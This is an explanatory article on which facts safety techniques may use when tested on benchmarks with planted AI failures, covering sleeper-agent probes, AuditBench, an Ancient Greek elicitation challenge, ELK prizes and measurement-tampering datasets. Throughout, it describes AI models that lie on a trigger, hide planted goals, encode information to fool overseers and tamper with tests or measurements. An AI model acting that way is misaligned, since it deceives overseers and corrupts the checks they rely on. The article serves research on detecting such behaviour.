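# Rules on what information a safety technique may use when tested on stress-test benchmarks

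## What stress-test benchmarks are and why their builders know too much

A stress-test benchmark is a small test into which researchers deliberately build an AI failure they fear, so that they can compare methods against it. The failure might be a language model that gives answers it has the knowledge to reject, a model that behaves well until a hidden signal appears in its input, or a system that corrupts the measurements people use to check its work (measurement tampering). The builders know where the failure is because they put it there, but people who deploy an unfamiliar model don't have this knowledge. A method that relies on it can score almost perfectly on the test and still be useless to them, so careful researchers state which facts a method may use.

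### Why researchers build failures on purpose

The most serious failures are too rare to test on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes a simulated replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff, in which an automated monitor graded the model's conduct from 0 to 4. The monitor flagged 34 tasks (0.063%) at severity 3, which covers acts such as deleting cloud data without asking, and none at severity 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Apart from false alarms, the monitor has only ever assigned severity 4 to synthetic cases that OpenAI made to check it.

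Other failures may not exist yet, or may only just be starting to appear. In tests described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI opportunities to sabotage safety research and found no clear attempts. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda thought it quite possible that the models of the time never deceived strategically in natural settings, meaning that they never tried to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. The incidents of 2026 weaken that guess. *Telling FIBS* (2026), by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, describes agents that escaped their test environments, hacked companies and tried to mislead people. But models rarely deceive unprompted, so these researchers had to provoke many of their examples of lying with deception games,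 instructions to lie and disreputable personas.

Even when a failure occurs, it may be impossible to tell which examples contain it. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini maintained this so consistently that they concluded the prompt had changed what the model believed, in which case "I am Qwen" is false without being a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues give a clearer example, in which two models make the same denial of having a certain hidden goal, but only one of them has it. A reader could not tell from the transcripts which denial was false, but the researchers could because they knew how each model had acquired its goals.

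This is why so much of the work uses model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can test methods on them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares them to laboratory mice with induced diseases. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses them because the ground truth about natural misalignment is often unknown and confounding factors are hard to control outside the laboratory. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess when asked.

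### An invented example: the word "lantern"

Suppose a researcher takes an ordinary chat model and trains it further on geography questions, using wrong answers when the prompt contains the word "lantern" and right answers otherwise. Afterwards the model names Canberra as the capital of Australia, but names Sydney if the prompt contains "lantern". The word is the trigger, the input feature that switches on the planted behaviour. The researcher writes 1,000 test prompts and puts the trigger in 100 of them, which gives her 100 lies and 900 honest answers. She records which answers are lies and which are honest, and these records are the ground-truth labels.

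A colleague now offers a lie detector. It is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. The probe gives each answer a score, and a higher score is supposed to mean the answer is more likely to be a lie. The usual summary of these scores is the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random positive example (here a lie) above a random negative one (an honest answer). Pairing each of 100 lies with each of 900 honest answers gives 90,000 pairs. If the lie has the higher score in 75,600 of them, the AUROC is 0.84. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

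The researcher's position differs from that of somebody who has just downloaded a model and wonders whether to trust it.

| Fact | Builder of the benchmark | User of an unknown model |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger | "lantern" | Does not know whether there is one |
| Which answers are lies | The 100 with the word in the prompt | Can look up some answers, seldom the ones that matter most |
| How many lies there are | 100 in 1,000 | Could be none, or one in a million |
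| Whether the model lies at all | Yes, by construction | This is what the user wants to find out |

All four facts are privileged information, because they are available only to someone who has the benchmark builder's knowledge and a user in real deployment would lack them. Each can substitute for actual detection. A detector that searches the prompt for "lantern" reaches an AUROC of 1 without examining the model. A developer with the labels can train the probe on them. Using the count causes a less obvious problem, because a detector that always flags the 100 highest-scoring answers will flag 100 honest answers when the model is honest. Even knowing that the model lies helps, since a developer who is sure there is something to find will discard every version of the detector that finds nothing.

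An information rule specifies what a tested method, and the people developing it, may and may not know or use. It covers the people because a developer who has seen the word "lantern" can design a suspiciously good detector even if the word never appears in the code. The rule should also specify the kind of access to the model. Black-box access covers only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access also includes its weights and activations, which a probe needs. White-box access is not in itself privileged information, since anyone who downloads a model's weights has it, but a customer who uses the model through a company's website does not.

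Published rules can be short. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the method may use a clean reference model and harmless, unlabelled text, but no labels for the behaviour, hints about its subject area or knowledge of the trigger's form. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied ways of getting true answers from a model when people cannot supply correct ones. While training a method, they did not allow themselves to use information about which distracting features they had put into the data, how many of the statements were true, or which items had a true answer at all.

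The closest real example to the lantern model is a set of experiments that Anthropic published in 2024. Its researchers had trained "sleeper agent" models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. They built a probe by taking the difference between the model's activations on two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with yes and once with no. Neither text had anything to do with years or code. The probe separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993. The researchers used prompts with the trigger only at the end, to grade the probe.

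### Why scoring needs the forbidden facts

Someone must use the labels to score a technique. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, wanted methods for questions that human experts cannot answer, but noted that experiments on such questions would have no ground truth for measuring progress. They therefore used questions with known answers and withheld the answers from the method. Their models make systematic errors when the name "Bob" is in the prompt, a trigger much like "lantern". Canavan and colleagues also grade on true labels and note that nobody would have them for the real task. In AuditBench, an AI investigator questions a model and submits ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and a second AI that has the right answer checks whether any guess matches.

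Scoring may use privileged information, but the rule has to keep that information out of the method. The usual way to do this is with held-out data, which is kept from both the method and its developers until the final score.

The labels have a second legitimate use. An AUROC of 0.84 is hard to judge alone, since the task may be so easy that anything reaches 0.84, or so hard that nothing could do better. Researchers therefore also report a ceiling, the score of a comparison method that is openly allowed the forbidden information. Canavan and colleagues train one of their probes directly on the true labels for this purpose. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), where a strong model learns from a weaker model's solutions, the comparison is a version trained only on solutions with correct final answers, a selection that the real setting makes impossible. With a baseline at the other end, the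 result becomes a fraction:

share of the gap recovered = (method score − baseline score) / (ceiling score − baseline score)

Suppose the baseline in the lantern benchmark is to ask the model whether it just lied, which gets an AUROC of 0.60, and a probe trained on the labels gets 0.90. The colleague's probe, with 0.84, has recovered (0.84 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.24 / 0.30 = 80% of the gap between those two scores.

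Mallen and colleagues use this formula, loosely following earlier work by Burns and colleagues. Averaged over their datasets, the baseline AUROC was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. Their best probe, trained only on easy questions in prompts without "Bob", recovered 75% of the gap on hard questions in prompts with "Bob", which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79. The fraction recovered can be misleading when the baseline and ceiling are close together. On a dataset of capital cities, with a baseline of 0.89 and a ceiling of 0.93, the same probe's fraction was −1.03, mostly because the gap it was divided by was so small. Readers therefore need the three raw scores as well as the fraction. A commenter on *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a post by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, proposed a standard of solving 90% of the problem without exploiting a gap between benchmark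 and reality. Judging a claim to meet that standard also requires the raw scores.

### How a good score can mislead

A high score on a stress-test benchmark can be misleading for three reasons. The technique may draw on the test answers, it may draw on facts about how the benchmark was built, or the benchmark may differ from reality even though everyone followed the rules. Information rules are meant to prevent the first two problems. The third needs other remedies, mainly better benchmarks.

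Even a little information from the test labels can greatly raise a technique's score. Some probes are trained without labels. They find a direction in the model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, but they don't identify which end is "true". Canavan and colleagues chose the orientation with the higher AUROC, which takes one yes-or-no fact from the labels. Mallen and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Fabien Roger that this step alone gave some probes with random weights a high AUROC. Selecting among many candidates uses more label information. Anthropic's researchers tried 1,000 random directions as a check on their sleeper-agent probe, and the best scored 0.953. They rightly reported this as a curiosity, since identifying the best direction requires the labels.

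Facts about how a benchmark was built can help a method even if nobody looks at an answer. In one test set of school mathematics problems that Shrivastava and colleagues used, every problem comes with exactly two candidate solutions, one right and one wrong. A method that exploits this can pick the better of the two without being able to recognise a correct solution on its own. The researchers did not let their methods do so at test time, since a user with a real problem may have only one candidate. The balance between true and false examples is another such fact. Canavan and colleagues trained methods to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones, using training sets in which 99% or all of the commands were safe. None of the methods that learned from those unlabelled commands got an AUROC above 0.75. Malicious commands are rare in practice, so a half-and-half training set would have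 made any method that depends on balance look better than it is.

The two leaks can overlap. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, lists several candidate answers to each question. Shrivastava and colleagues describe a consistency check on it that accepts a set of labels only if answers with the same label share a true label. The check reveals which answers share a truth value without revealing whether any of them is true. If one answer is blatantly false to the model, the rest of its group must be false too.

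Even without a leak, the lantern probe could still fail on a model whose lying nobody planted. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model trained to answer wrongly at a cue is deceiving anyone. It may be responding by reflex, and a probe that detects the reflex might not detect planned deception. Anthropic's researchers raised a related worry about their own result of 0.993. The sleeper agents' activations differed so strongly between prompts that would and would not trigger the bad behaviour that many simple methods would have found the difference. The researchers suspected that this was partly due to how they had planted the behaviour.

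*AuditBench* shows how much a tool's measured benefit can depend on the way a behaviour was planted. The best tool raised the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%, but most of the gain came on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The gain was modest on models that had learned from example conversations, and it largely vanished when those models had also had the stronger training against confessing. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the training recipe also affects what researchers conclude about white-box methods. They propose checking that every organism has the planted flaw, keeps the original model's general abilities, and still has natural-looking reasoning and activations.

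## Deciding which facts a method may use

A fact is privileged only in relation to some user, so an information rule has to start from a description of the real situation that the benchmark stands for. A researcher can get from that description to a rule in five steps:

1. Describe the deployment: who will use the method, on which model, and what they want to find out.
2. List every fact that the builder of the benchmark holds.
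3. Ask of each fact who would have it in that deployment, when they would have it, and what it would cost them.
4. Sort the facts into allowed, forbidden, and allowed if declared.
5. Say whether each permission or ban applies to the method, to the people developing it, or to both.

Which facts a method may use depends on the real situation the benchmark stands for. The lantern model, for example, answers geography questions wrongly when the prompt contains the word "lantern". If the benchmark stands for a person who has downloaded somebody else's model, a method may not read the training data, because that person doesn't have it. If the same benchmark stands for a company that fears someone has tampered with its own training data, a method may read the data, because the company's staff can. Searching the data for wrong answers about geography might well turn up the word.

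The second step is easy to leave incomplete because builders remember the labels and the trigger but tend to overlook facts that never seemed secret, such as the proportion of lies, the format of the questions, how strict the grader is, and the fact that there is something to find.

Timing, which the third step covers, was a problem for an algorithm that Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce. The algorithm labels statements as true or false without human help, by looking for a set of labels that fit together. On one dataset, the accuracy of its labels climbed to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had finished a batch of 256. A user without the true labels would not know when to stop it, so the researchers thought it unfair to report the higher figure. A rule can still allow some true labels if users could afford them. A user who can't label 256 items may be able to pay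 an expert to label 20, so the rule can allow 20 labels and state the number. For similar reasons, rules commonly allow labels on easy items, which people can check for themselves.

"Allowed if declared" is for facts that only some users would have, and for assumptions that can't be removed from a method. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues for declaring them in computer vision, where researchers call a method "unsupervised" if it needs no human labels. A model that learns from unlabeled images to pick out objects still gets human help, because photographers centered the objects and dataset creators chose which pictures to keep. Lao wants authors to disclose such assumptions and say which component depends on which assumption, because otherwise readers compare methods that had very different amounts of help.

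Shrivastava and colleagues, for example, declared that all their results came from idealised conditions, including roughly balanced training data. Some of their methods showed the model examples of which half were labelled true and half false. They warned that such methods did significantly worse in more realistic settings, such as the unbalanced training sets that Canavan and colleagues, an overlapping team, later used.

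### A worked case: Ancient Greek homework

In April 2026, AI safety researcher Daniel Filan published a small challenge that shows the difficulty of all five steps. He had given Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, a fill-in-the-blanks exercise from his Ancient Greek textbook, and it made mistakes that he could spot after a week of study. The model could fix the mistakes when he hinted at them. The challenge was to get a fully correct answer from Opus 4.6, and nobody who had studied Greek or knew what the mistakes were could enter. Entrants sent Filan a prompt or an answer, and he told them whether it was right.

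Filan (2026) explained in *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* that the mistakes were in the accents. Greek words change their accents depending on the words next to them. The word for "Greek", Ἑλληνικός, has an acute accent on its last vowel when it stands alone, but a grave one in Ἑλληνικὸς λόγος, "Greek word". Opus 4.6 made some of these changes and missed others. When Filan translated the passage into English himself and had the model translate it back into Greek, all the accents were correct, which is his best evidence that the model had learned the rules.

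Filan wanted to mimic a situation in which an AI can do a task, people want it done, and they can't check the result. The ban on Greek serves this purpose because an entrant's ignorance of the language represents ignorance that no amount of study would cure. It therefore doesn't matter that a student who only wanted correct homework could learn enough Greek in about a week, as Filan had.

| Fact | Would people have it if nobody could check the task? | Filan's ruling |
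|---|---|---|
| The correct answers | No | "Definitely cheating" to put them in the prompt |
| The mistakes are in the accents | No | Nobody who knew this could enter |
| A particular answer is wrong | No | "Sort of cheating" to feed it to Claude |
| How often people succeed | Not on a new task | "Somewhat cheating" to tell Claude |
| The contents of Greek textbooks | Doubtful | Allowed in the prompt, but entrants could not study them |
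| Whatever Greek Claude can teach | Yes | Allowed |
| Opus 4.6 fails the exercise by default | No | He told everyone |

Most of these rulings came after the launch. The original post covered little about cheating beyond who could enter. A day later Filan added a paragraph on the spirit of the challenge, which included the three grades of cheating and the permission to give Claude every Ancient Greek textbook. A reader also asked whether Claude could teach an entrant enough Greek to check its work. Filan thought so, as long as the entrant didn't also learn from other sources, such as the human-written textbooks that Claude could be given.

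This makes sense because Claude had presumably read the textbooks in training, so an entrant who pasted one in gave it little new information. An entrant who had read one could have checked the answers, which the challenge was meant to rule out. Allowing textbooks still fits the imagined deployment poorly, because a task that nobody can check is unlikely to have one. The label "somewhat cheating" is also a weakness. It discourages honest entrants from using a fact, but an entrant who had told Claude the success rate and then got the right answer would not know whether the result counted. By the test in the third step, both of the half-forbidden facts should be forbidden.

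Some people also questioned the marking standard. At least one thought it unfair to expect Claude to change the words it was filling in, including their accents. Filan replied that other exercises in the book require such changes, and that Opus 4.6 was already changing some of the accents. His defence is reasonable, but the complaint shows that builders can easily leave the marking standard off the list. Filan knew that a single wrong accent meant failure, but entrants had to guess this from the words "without any errors".

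Filan also had to limit what people learned from his verdicts. Entrants posted their answers in public, and he replied that they contained errors. Each reply was a ground-truth label that a user in the imagined deployment would never get. He asked people not to exploit these labels, for instance by showing Claude a rejected answer as an example of a wrong one. He would tolerate five attempts from one person, but more might annoy him.

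The limit was sensible because entrants with enough attempts could find the answer by elimination. Suppose an entrant has worked out that only five words are in doubt, each with two possible accents. That leaves 32 versions of the exercise, so an entrant allowed 31 submissions can identify the right one without understanding any Greek. If Filan had marked each word separately, one submission would have been enough. A limit per person is less effective when the verdicts are public, since entrants can learn from each other's failures. AI agents that can submit thousands of attempts can learn far more from the verdicts.

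No amendment could withdraw the last fact in the table, which was that the default answer was wrong. Everyone who read the announcement knew this, whereas a user who cannot check the answer might accept the first one. Entrants used this knowledge, typically by telling Claude to look for mistakes in its work or by generating many answers and having Claude pick the best. Filan received slightly more than 20 submissions. None succeeded with Opus 4.6, and his impression was that on average they did worse than the plain prompt.

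A gap in the rule, unrelated to Greek, ended the challenge. Just over a week after the launch, Anthropic released Opus 4.7. Filan first tried it without realising that its extended reasoning was off, and it got the exercise wrong. With the setting on, it solved it at the first attempt. His original post had covered only Opus 4.6, but some entrants believed that the new model was allowed, and for a while so did he. They posted correct answers publicly, and he declared the challenge solved and then retired it, with a $50 prize for the first person to solve it using Opus 4.7.

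A newer model that does the task reliably is in effect an answer key. The answers were privileged on 7 April, but by the end of the month most entrants could get such a model for the price of a subscription. This is why the third step is to ask when a user would have a fact, and why a rule needs a date and the exact version of every model it covers.

### How strict the rule should be

Researchers disagree mostly about facts that a user might or might not have. Those who would forbid these facts argue that a method should work for the user who knows least. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, compares this attitude with cryptography. Cryptographers design for an eavesdropper who reads every message, even though most messages have no eavesdropper. A scheme that withstands such an eavesdropper also works in milder conditions, but the reverse may not hold. Similarly, safety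 researchers sometimes assume that they will have no tools for interpreting a model's internals. They expect to have some, but they want an alternative in case those tools work poorly.

A contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), held in early 2022, had a very strict rule. ELK means getting a model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answers. *Prizes for ELK proposals* (Alignment Research Center, 2022) offered each winner $5,000 to $50,000 for a written training strategy. The strategy had to survive every counterexample on a published list, but entrants did not have to run an experiment. Each counterexample described a possible world in which the strategy produces a model that gives bad answers despite knowing better.

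The list set out what each party could know. The people questioning the model have AI assistants but a limited budget for training them, and the model understands things that the people cannot learn within that budget. The people also cannot think of questions that would be hard for a model that just predicts what they would believe. The Center did not apply this limit to the algorithm's designer, because it could not rule out that an entrant would find a trick for generating such questions. Practice cases are of little use because the Center assumed that some tampering leaves no trace and has nothing in common, in terms people can understand, with the tampering they can detect.

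Although the rule was strict, the Alignment Research Center warned that the "rules of the game" were not fully precise. Any new counterexample it posted in the comments applied to everyone who entered afterwards. The Center received 197 proposals and, according to its *ELK prize results* (2022), awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in all. It described making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly inconsistent standards between the first and second halves of the contest.

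It was hard to decide when an objection assumed something new. One family of proposals rewarded the model for answers that a second AI found useful. A dishonest model could satisfy the simple versions by hiding information in its choice of words. The Center thought a model could essentially always do this, so it gave these proposals only honourable mentions. Improved versions prevented this, and to defeat them a model would have to encode information in its claims about matters that no observation settles, such as events on the dark side of the moon. The Center counted this as a substantive extra assumption and paid prizes for them. Others could have drawn the line elsewhere, and a rule that forbids everything "a user might not know" will produce similar disputes.

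Shlegeris's main point holds: a method that never uses a fact loses nothing when the fact is missing. But such a method may be a poor choice for users who do have the fact. Suppose that one lie detector makes no assumption about the trigger and reaches an AUROC of 0.75 on every model. A second detector relies on the trigger being a single word, and it reaches 0.95 when this is true and 0.55 when it is false. If a fraction p of the models a user will meet have single-word triggers, the second detector averages

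0.95p + 0.55(1 − p)

which is above 0.75 whenever p is more than one half. At p = 0.9 the average is 0.91. If the rule forbids the assumption, the second detector never appears in the results, and the user with p = 0.9 settles for 0.75.

How large p is depends on whether anyone is trying to make it small. Shlegeris separates two reasons for pessimism that he thinks people often confuse. If an adversary is searching for a weak spot, the rarity of weak spots hardly matters, because the adversary will look until one turns up. Their frequency matters mainly when nobody is searching. For example, an attacker who has read about the second detector will choose a two-word trigger, which reduces p to nearly zero. If a flaw arose by accident, nobody has deliberately lowered p, and somebody could try to measure it. It therefore seems right to be strict about assumptions that an adversary could make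 false. There is much less reason to ban information that no adversary can take away, such as a company's record of how it trained its own model.

The argument for permissive rules starts from such records. Developers know a great deal about their models, and they can also build practice cases by training copies with planted flaws and labelling the results. Those labels pass the third step, since anyone able to train the model could have made them. Nobody knows in advance how closely the practice cases resemble the real failure. The Alignment Research Center assumed no useful resemblance. The AuditBench results are less discouraging, but a tool's value still depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. A rule can allow practice cases and still test the resemblance, as long as the flaws in the final test are planted in a different way.

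A more radical permissive argument comes from ordinary benchmarks of ability. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish training on the test data, which everyone condemns, from training on the test task, which means using knowledge of what the test will be like. They regard the second as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Comparing 56 models, they found that those trained after November 2023 beat older ones given the same computing power by 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After they trained all 56 on the same large collection of similar questions, the lead shrank to about half a point on each test.

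Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, they gave the extra practice to only some of the older models, which recreated a lead of about the same size, and then removed the lead by giving all the models the practice. In the second, they took grade-school science questions on which newer and older models were level and changed only the format, so that the model saw all four options and picked one. The newer models then led by 12 points, which means that much of the apparent progress was familiarity with multiple choice.

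They conclude that evaluators should give every model the same amount of preparation instead of trying to prohibit it. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training afterwards, and athletes everywhere took it up.

This remedy makes a ranking fair. It also suits base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, because users generally adapt them to a task before deployment and so can do the same preparation. A stress-test benchmark, however, is meant to predict whether a method will work for somebody who lacks certain facts and cannot look them up. If every lie detector trains on the trigger and the labels, the ranking among them may be fair, but the scores show only how well they work for a user who already knows which answers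 are lies.

Two parts of the argument do apply here. First, if a leak only makes a team familiar with the test's format, organisers can give every team the same unlabelled practice items so that nobody gains an advantage. Second, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that evaluators generally cannot detect, forbid or discourage preparation for a test. To the extent that they are right, a ban that nobody can check mainly penalises the people who obey it. It is better to withhold the facts that would spoil the test and permit the rest, provided their use is declared.

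### Knowledge that people cannot put aside

A researcher who has read that a benchmark contains models that lie in response to a trigger cannot forget it, so she will look for triggers. Deleting the labels from her computer doesn't help. If she is asked to work as if she didn't know, neither she nor anyone else can verify that she did.

Filan dealt with this by excluding people, which was feasible because few AI researchers have studied Ancient Greek and the answers were not online. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, applied the same idea to software. He spent about $100 running a team of AI agents on the exercise and told them not to read the comments under the post, which contained other people's attempts and Filan's verdicts. The agents failed the exercise. Exclusion stops working once the information is public, and Filan has now published the accent rules.

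Two people learned the answer and still looked for a method that would find it. One of them, after a failed attempt, got a correct answer from Opus 4.6 by stressing how much room it had to think and describing the grader as "maximally strict". Filan called the run "non-cheating-seeming" and gave partial credit. The instructions don't require Greek, and someone who didn't know the answer could have written them. But someone who knows that the fault is tiny has an extra reason to insist on strictness, and also knows when to stop prompting. The transcript alone can't show how much that knowledge helped. The other person spent two hours on the problem before hearing the answer and another 15 minutes afterwards, but still could not devise a procedure that would work on similar problems.

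Knowing one answer helps much less when the test includes items that the developer has never seen. Filan considered having entrants submit a prompt, which he would run on a private exercise. He decided against it, partly because of the work and partly because he foresaw "annoying judgement calls" about what counts as cheating. An entrant might paste in the accent rules, which Filan would forbid, or might write "check every mark on every letter", which is harder to judge. A new exercise on accents does not solve this, because the entrant's knowledge that accents matter still applies.

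The remedy is to vary whatever the developers already know. A second exercise could depend on word order, and a third could be in another language. For the lantern benchmark, the final test could include models triggered by a phrase or a date, and some honest models with no trigger. The researcher would then know in advance only that some of the models may lie under some condition. Any worried user also suspects this, and it is general enough that a method should be allowed to use it.

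Developers should declare any remaining foreknowledge of the benchmark. They can write down what they knew about it when they began, and give a reason for each design choice that would make sense to someone who had read only the description of the deployment. "Lies may depend on a cue, so we compare the model's answers under many different prompts" meets this standard, but "We compare prompts with and without common nouns" needs an explanation. Developers can invent plausible reasons afterwards, so the exercise proves nothing by itself, but it helps readers see which choices are supported only by foreknowledge.

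### A model rule

For the lantern benchmark, with the final test varied in this way, a rule could be as short as this:

1. This benchmark stands for a person who has downloaded a chat model and wants to know which of its answers, if any, are lies.
2. The method and its developers may use the model's weights and activations, any public text without labels for this test, and practice models that they train and label themselves.
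3. Neither the method nor its developers may use the test labels, the triggers, the number of lies, the data that planted the flaws, or any score that depends on these. Only the grader uses them, once, at the end.
4. A method may rely on an assumption that some users could not make, such as "the trigger is a single word". Its developers must declare the assumption, and the grader will report separate scores for models where it is true and where it is false.
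5. Developers must list what they knew about the benchmark before they started, and give a reason for each main design choice that does not depend on that knowledge.
6. This rule covers only the model versions named here and takes effect on the date above. The organiser will answer questions about it in public, and each answer will apply to everyone who enters afterwards.

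## Rules when correct labels are missing: measurement tampering and truth elicitation

The model rule for the lantern benchmark lets developers build practice cases and label them. That doesn't help much when people can't tell right answers from wrong ones in the cases that matter. Researchers have written information rules for two kinds of benchmark that simulate this situation. Measurement-tampering benchmarks represent users who can measure whether a task went well, but whose AI may have corrupted the measurements. Truth-elicitation benchmarks represent users whose model may be able to answer their questions correctly, but who can't check its answers. Both rules let a method learn from easy cases with correct labels and hard cases without correct labels, but they differ in what else they allow.

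### Trusted and untrusted examples

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) consider a developer who first trains an AI to imitate people and then rewards it for actions that produce good measurements. For example, a coding AI rewarded for passing tests might alter the tests instead of writing code that works. Overseers understand the AI's actions well enough to rule out tampering while it is still imitating people, but they may not after the reward training.

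The data is split into a trusted set and an untrusted set. In the trusted set, every measurement is correct, so a method can use the measurements as labels. In the untrusted set, a method gets the input text and the measurements, but some of the measurements are wrong. An untrusted example whose measurements are all positive may be a real positive, in which the desired outcome occurred, or a fake positive, in which it didn't. The method must score real positives above fake ones.

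In the simplest of the four datasets, each example is a short Python program about a diamond in a vault. The program puts the diamond in the vault, then runs code for a "protector" and code for a "robber". Three measurements then check whether anything in the vault is as shiny as a diamond, whether anything is as hard as one, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the protector's code adds a rock as hard as a diamond and overwrites the other two checks so they always succeed. The robber's code then removes the diamond, but all three measurements are still positive.

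The researchers wrote 29 easy and 76 hard templates for these actions, and made sure that the easy ones could not produce tampering. Trusted programs use only easy templates, while untrusted programs use both kinds. This gives 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples:

| Training examples | Number | Measurements | Does the method know whether the diamond is there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, diamond present | 2,500 | All positive | Yes |
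| Trusted, diamond gone | 2,500 | All negative | Yes |
| Untrusted, real positives | 8,000 | All positive | No |
| Untrusted, fake positives | 2,000 | All positive | No |
| Untrusted, negative | 7,000 | All negative | It can infer that the diamond is almost certainly gone |
| Untrusted, inconsistent | 3,000 | Some positive, some negative | It can infer that the diamond is almost certainly gone |

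A method therefore sees 10,000 untrusted programs with perfect measurements and has to work out which 2,000 of them are fakes.

Fake positives make up 10% of the untrusted training examples but 40% of the validation set used for grading. The researchers kept the training share low because they didn't expect tampering to be common in reality, and they raised the grading share because the score depends on those examples. This difference doesn't give a method any forbidden help, because the score is an AUROC that compares real positives with fake ones, and adding more fakes of the same kind makes it less noisy without raising it.

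Even with a good ranking, someone must choose the score below which an example counts as suspicious, and the best cut-off depends on how common fakes are. Roger and colleagues showed that this choice can sometimes be made without labels. They fitted two bell curves to the unlabelled scores, treated the lower curve as the fakes, and chose a cut-off intended to let 5% of fakes through. Their two best techniques let through 3.8% and 3.5%. They warned that real tampering may come in several varieties, which would make the scores harder to separate in this way.

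The validation set also leaves out a large group of cases in which the diamond is still there but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. A diamond detector and a tampering detector would classify these cases differently, and either could be used to remove the incentive to tamper. Only the grader needs the hidden facts to filter these cases out, so the filtering doesn't break the rule. But a user can't filter them out, and the AUROC doesn't measure how a method handles them.

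### Why the rule allows no labelled tampering

The rule forbids developers from showing a method even a few known cases of tampering, and Roger and colleagues give two reasons. Someone would have to label those cases using an additional measurement, such as a person's judgement after looking at the data, and the researchers wanted techniques that would still work if the AI could fool that person too. It might also be too hard for people to construct a convincing fake while understanding the situation well enough to be sure of the truth.

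These reasons are weaker for partial tampering, where an AI corrupts some measurements and leaves others intact. The researchers acknowledge this and say they kept such cases out of the trusted set mostly for simplicity. They even suggest that, in practice, people could make examples of partial tampering by hand. A company worried about its coding AI could presumably break one of three tests on purpose and record this. A rule for that company could allow these examples, provided it stated how many there were. Testing under the stricter rule shows what a method can do without such examples, but may underestimate what the company could achieve with them.

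The rule also restricts the kind of model that may be used. On some of the datasets, a developer could get the right answer by asking a capable chat model, and in one dataset the "ground truth" is GPT-4's answer to a direct question. The researchers ruled this out because they thought that, in cases beyond human understanding, a chat model would probably output what people would believe. They instead trained small models, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, to predict the measurements. To predict what the checks will show, such a model may need to infer where the diamond is.

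### Learning from failed tampering

The most successful permitted technique on most of the datasets is called "probing for evidence of tampering". It uses the fact that overseers can see when measurements contradict each other. If one camera shows a diamond and another shows an empty vault, something has gone wrong, even if nobody knows what. The technique has four steps:

1. Train a language model to predict every measurement, using both the trusted and the untrusted examples.
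2. Keep the trusted examples and the untrusted examples with inconsistent measurements, and set everything else aside.
3. Train a probe on the model's activations to tell these two groups apart.
4. Apply the probe to the untrusted examples whose measurements are all positive. The more an example resembles the inconsistent group, the more likely it is to be a fake.

No step uses a label that a user would not have. On the diamond data, the probe is trained on 5,000 trusted programs and 3,000 inconsistent ones, with no examples of fully successful tampering. It can work only if the model represents failed and successful tampering similarly.

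The four datasets test this assumption to different degrees. The training shares in the table are out of the untrusted examples for the diamond and program datasets, and out of all training examples for the other two.

| Dataset | Measurements | Fakes in training | Fakes in grading | Result against a ceiling trained on the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Three checks of the vault's contents | 10% | 40% | Four techniques beat the simple baselines, and the best had an AUROC of 0.93 |
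| Stories about an AI with a profit target | GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find in three inquiries | 13% | 13% | The best technique beat the baselines but was far below a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Text properties | Whether a rewritten text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | 2% | 21% | The best technique beat the baselines but did not come close to the ceiling |
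| Function correctness | Whether a program passes each of its tests | 5% | 40% | No technique improved much on the simple baselines, which were far below the ceiling |

Roger and colleagues describe the diamond result inconsistently, saying in one place that no technique came close to the ceiling and in another that four techniques came close to matching it. The AUROCs are more informative. Probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93. Probing for any difference between trusted and untrusted positives scored 0.91, because fakes tended to look stranger than real positives.

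The technique needs inconsistent measurements to be good evidence of tampering, but they are poor evidence in the two datasets with the worst results. For example, a program with an ordinary bug can pass four tests and fail a fifth without any tampering. The researchers were unsure whether their techniques or the datasets were to blame. Either way, developers should declare the assumption that inconsistent measurements indicate tampering, because only some users will be able to make it.

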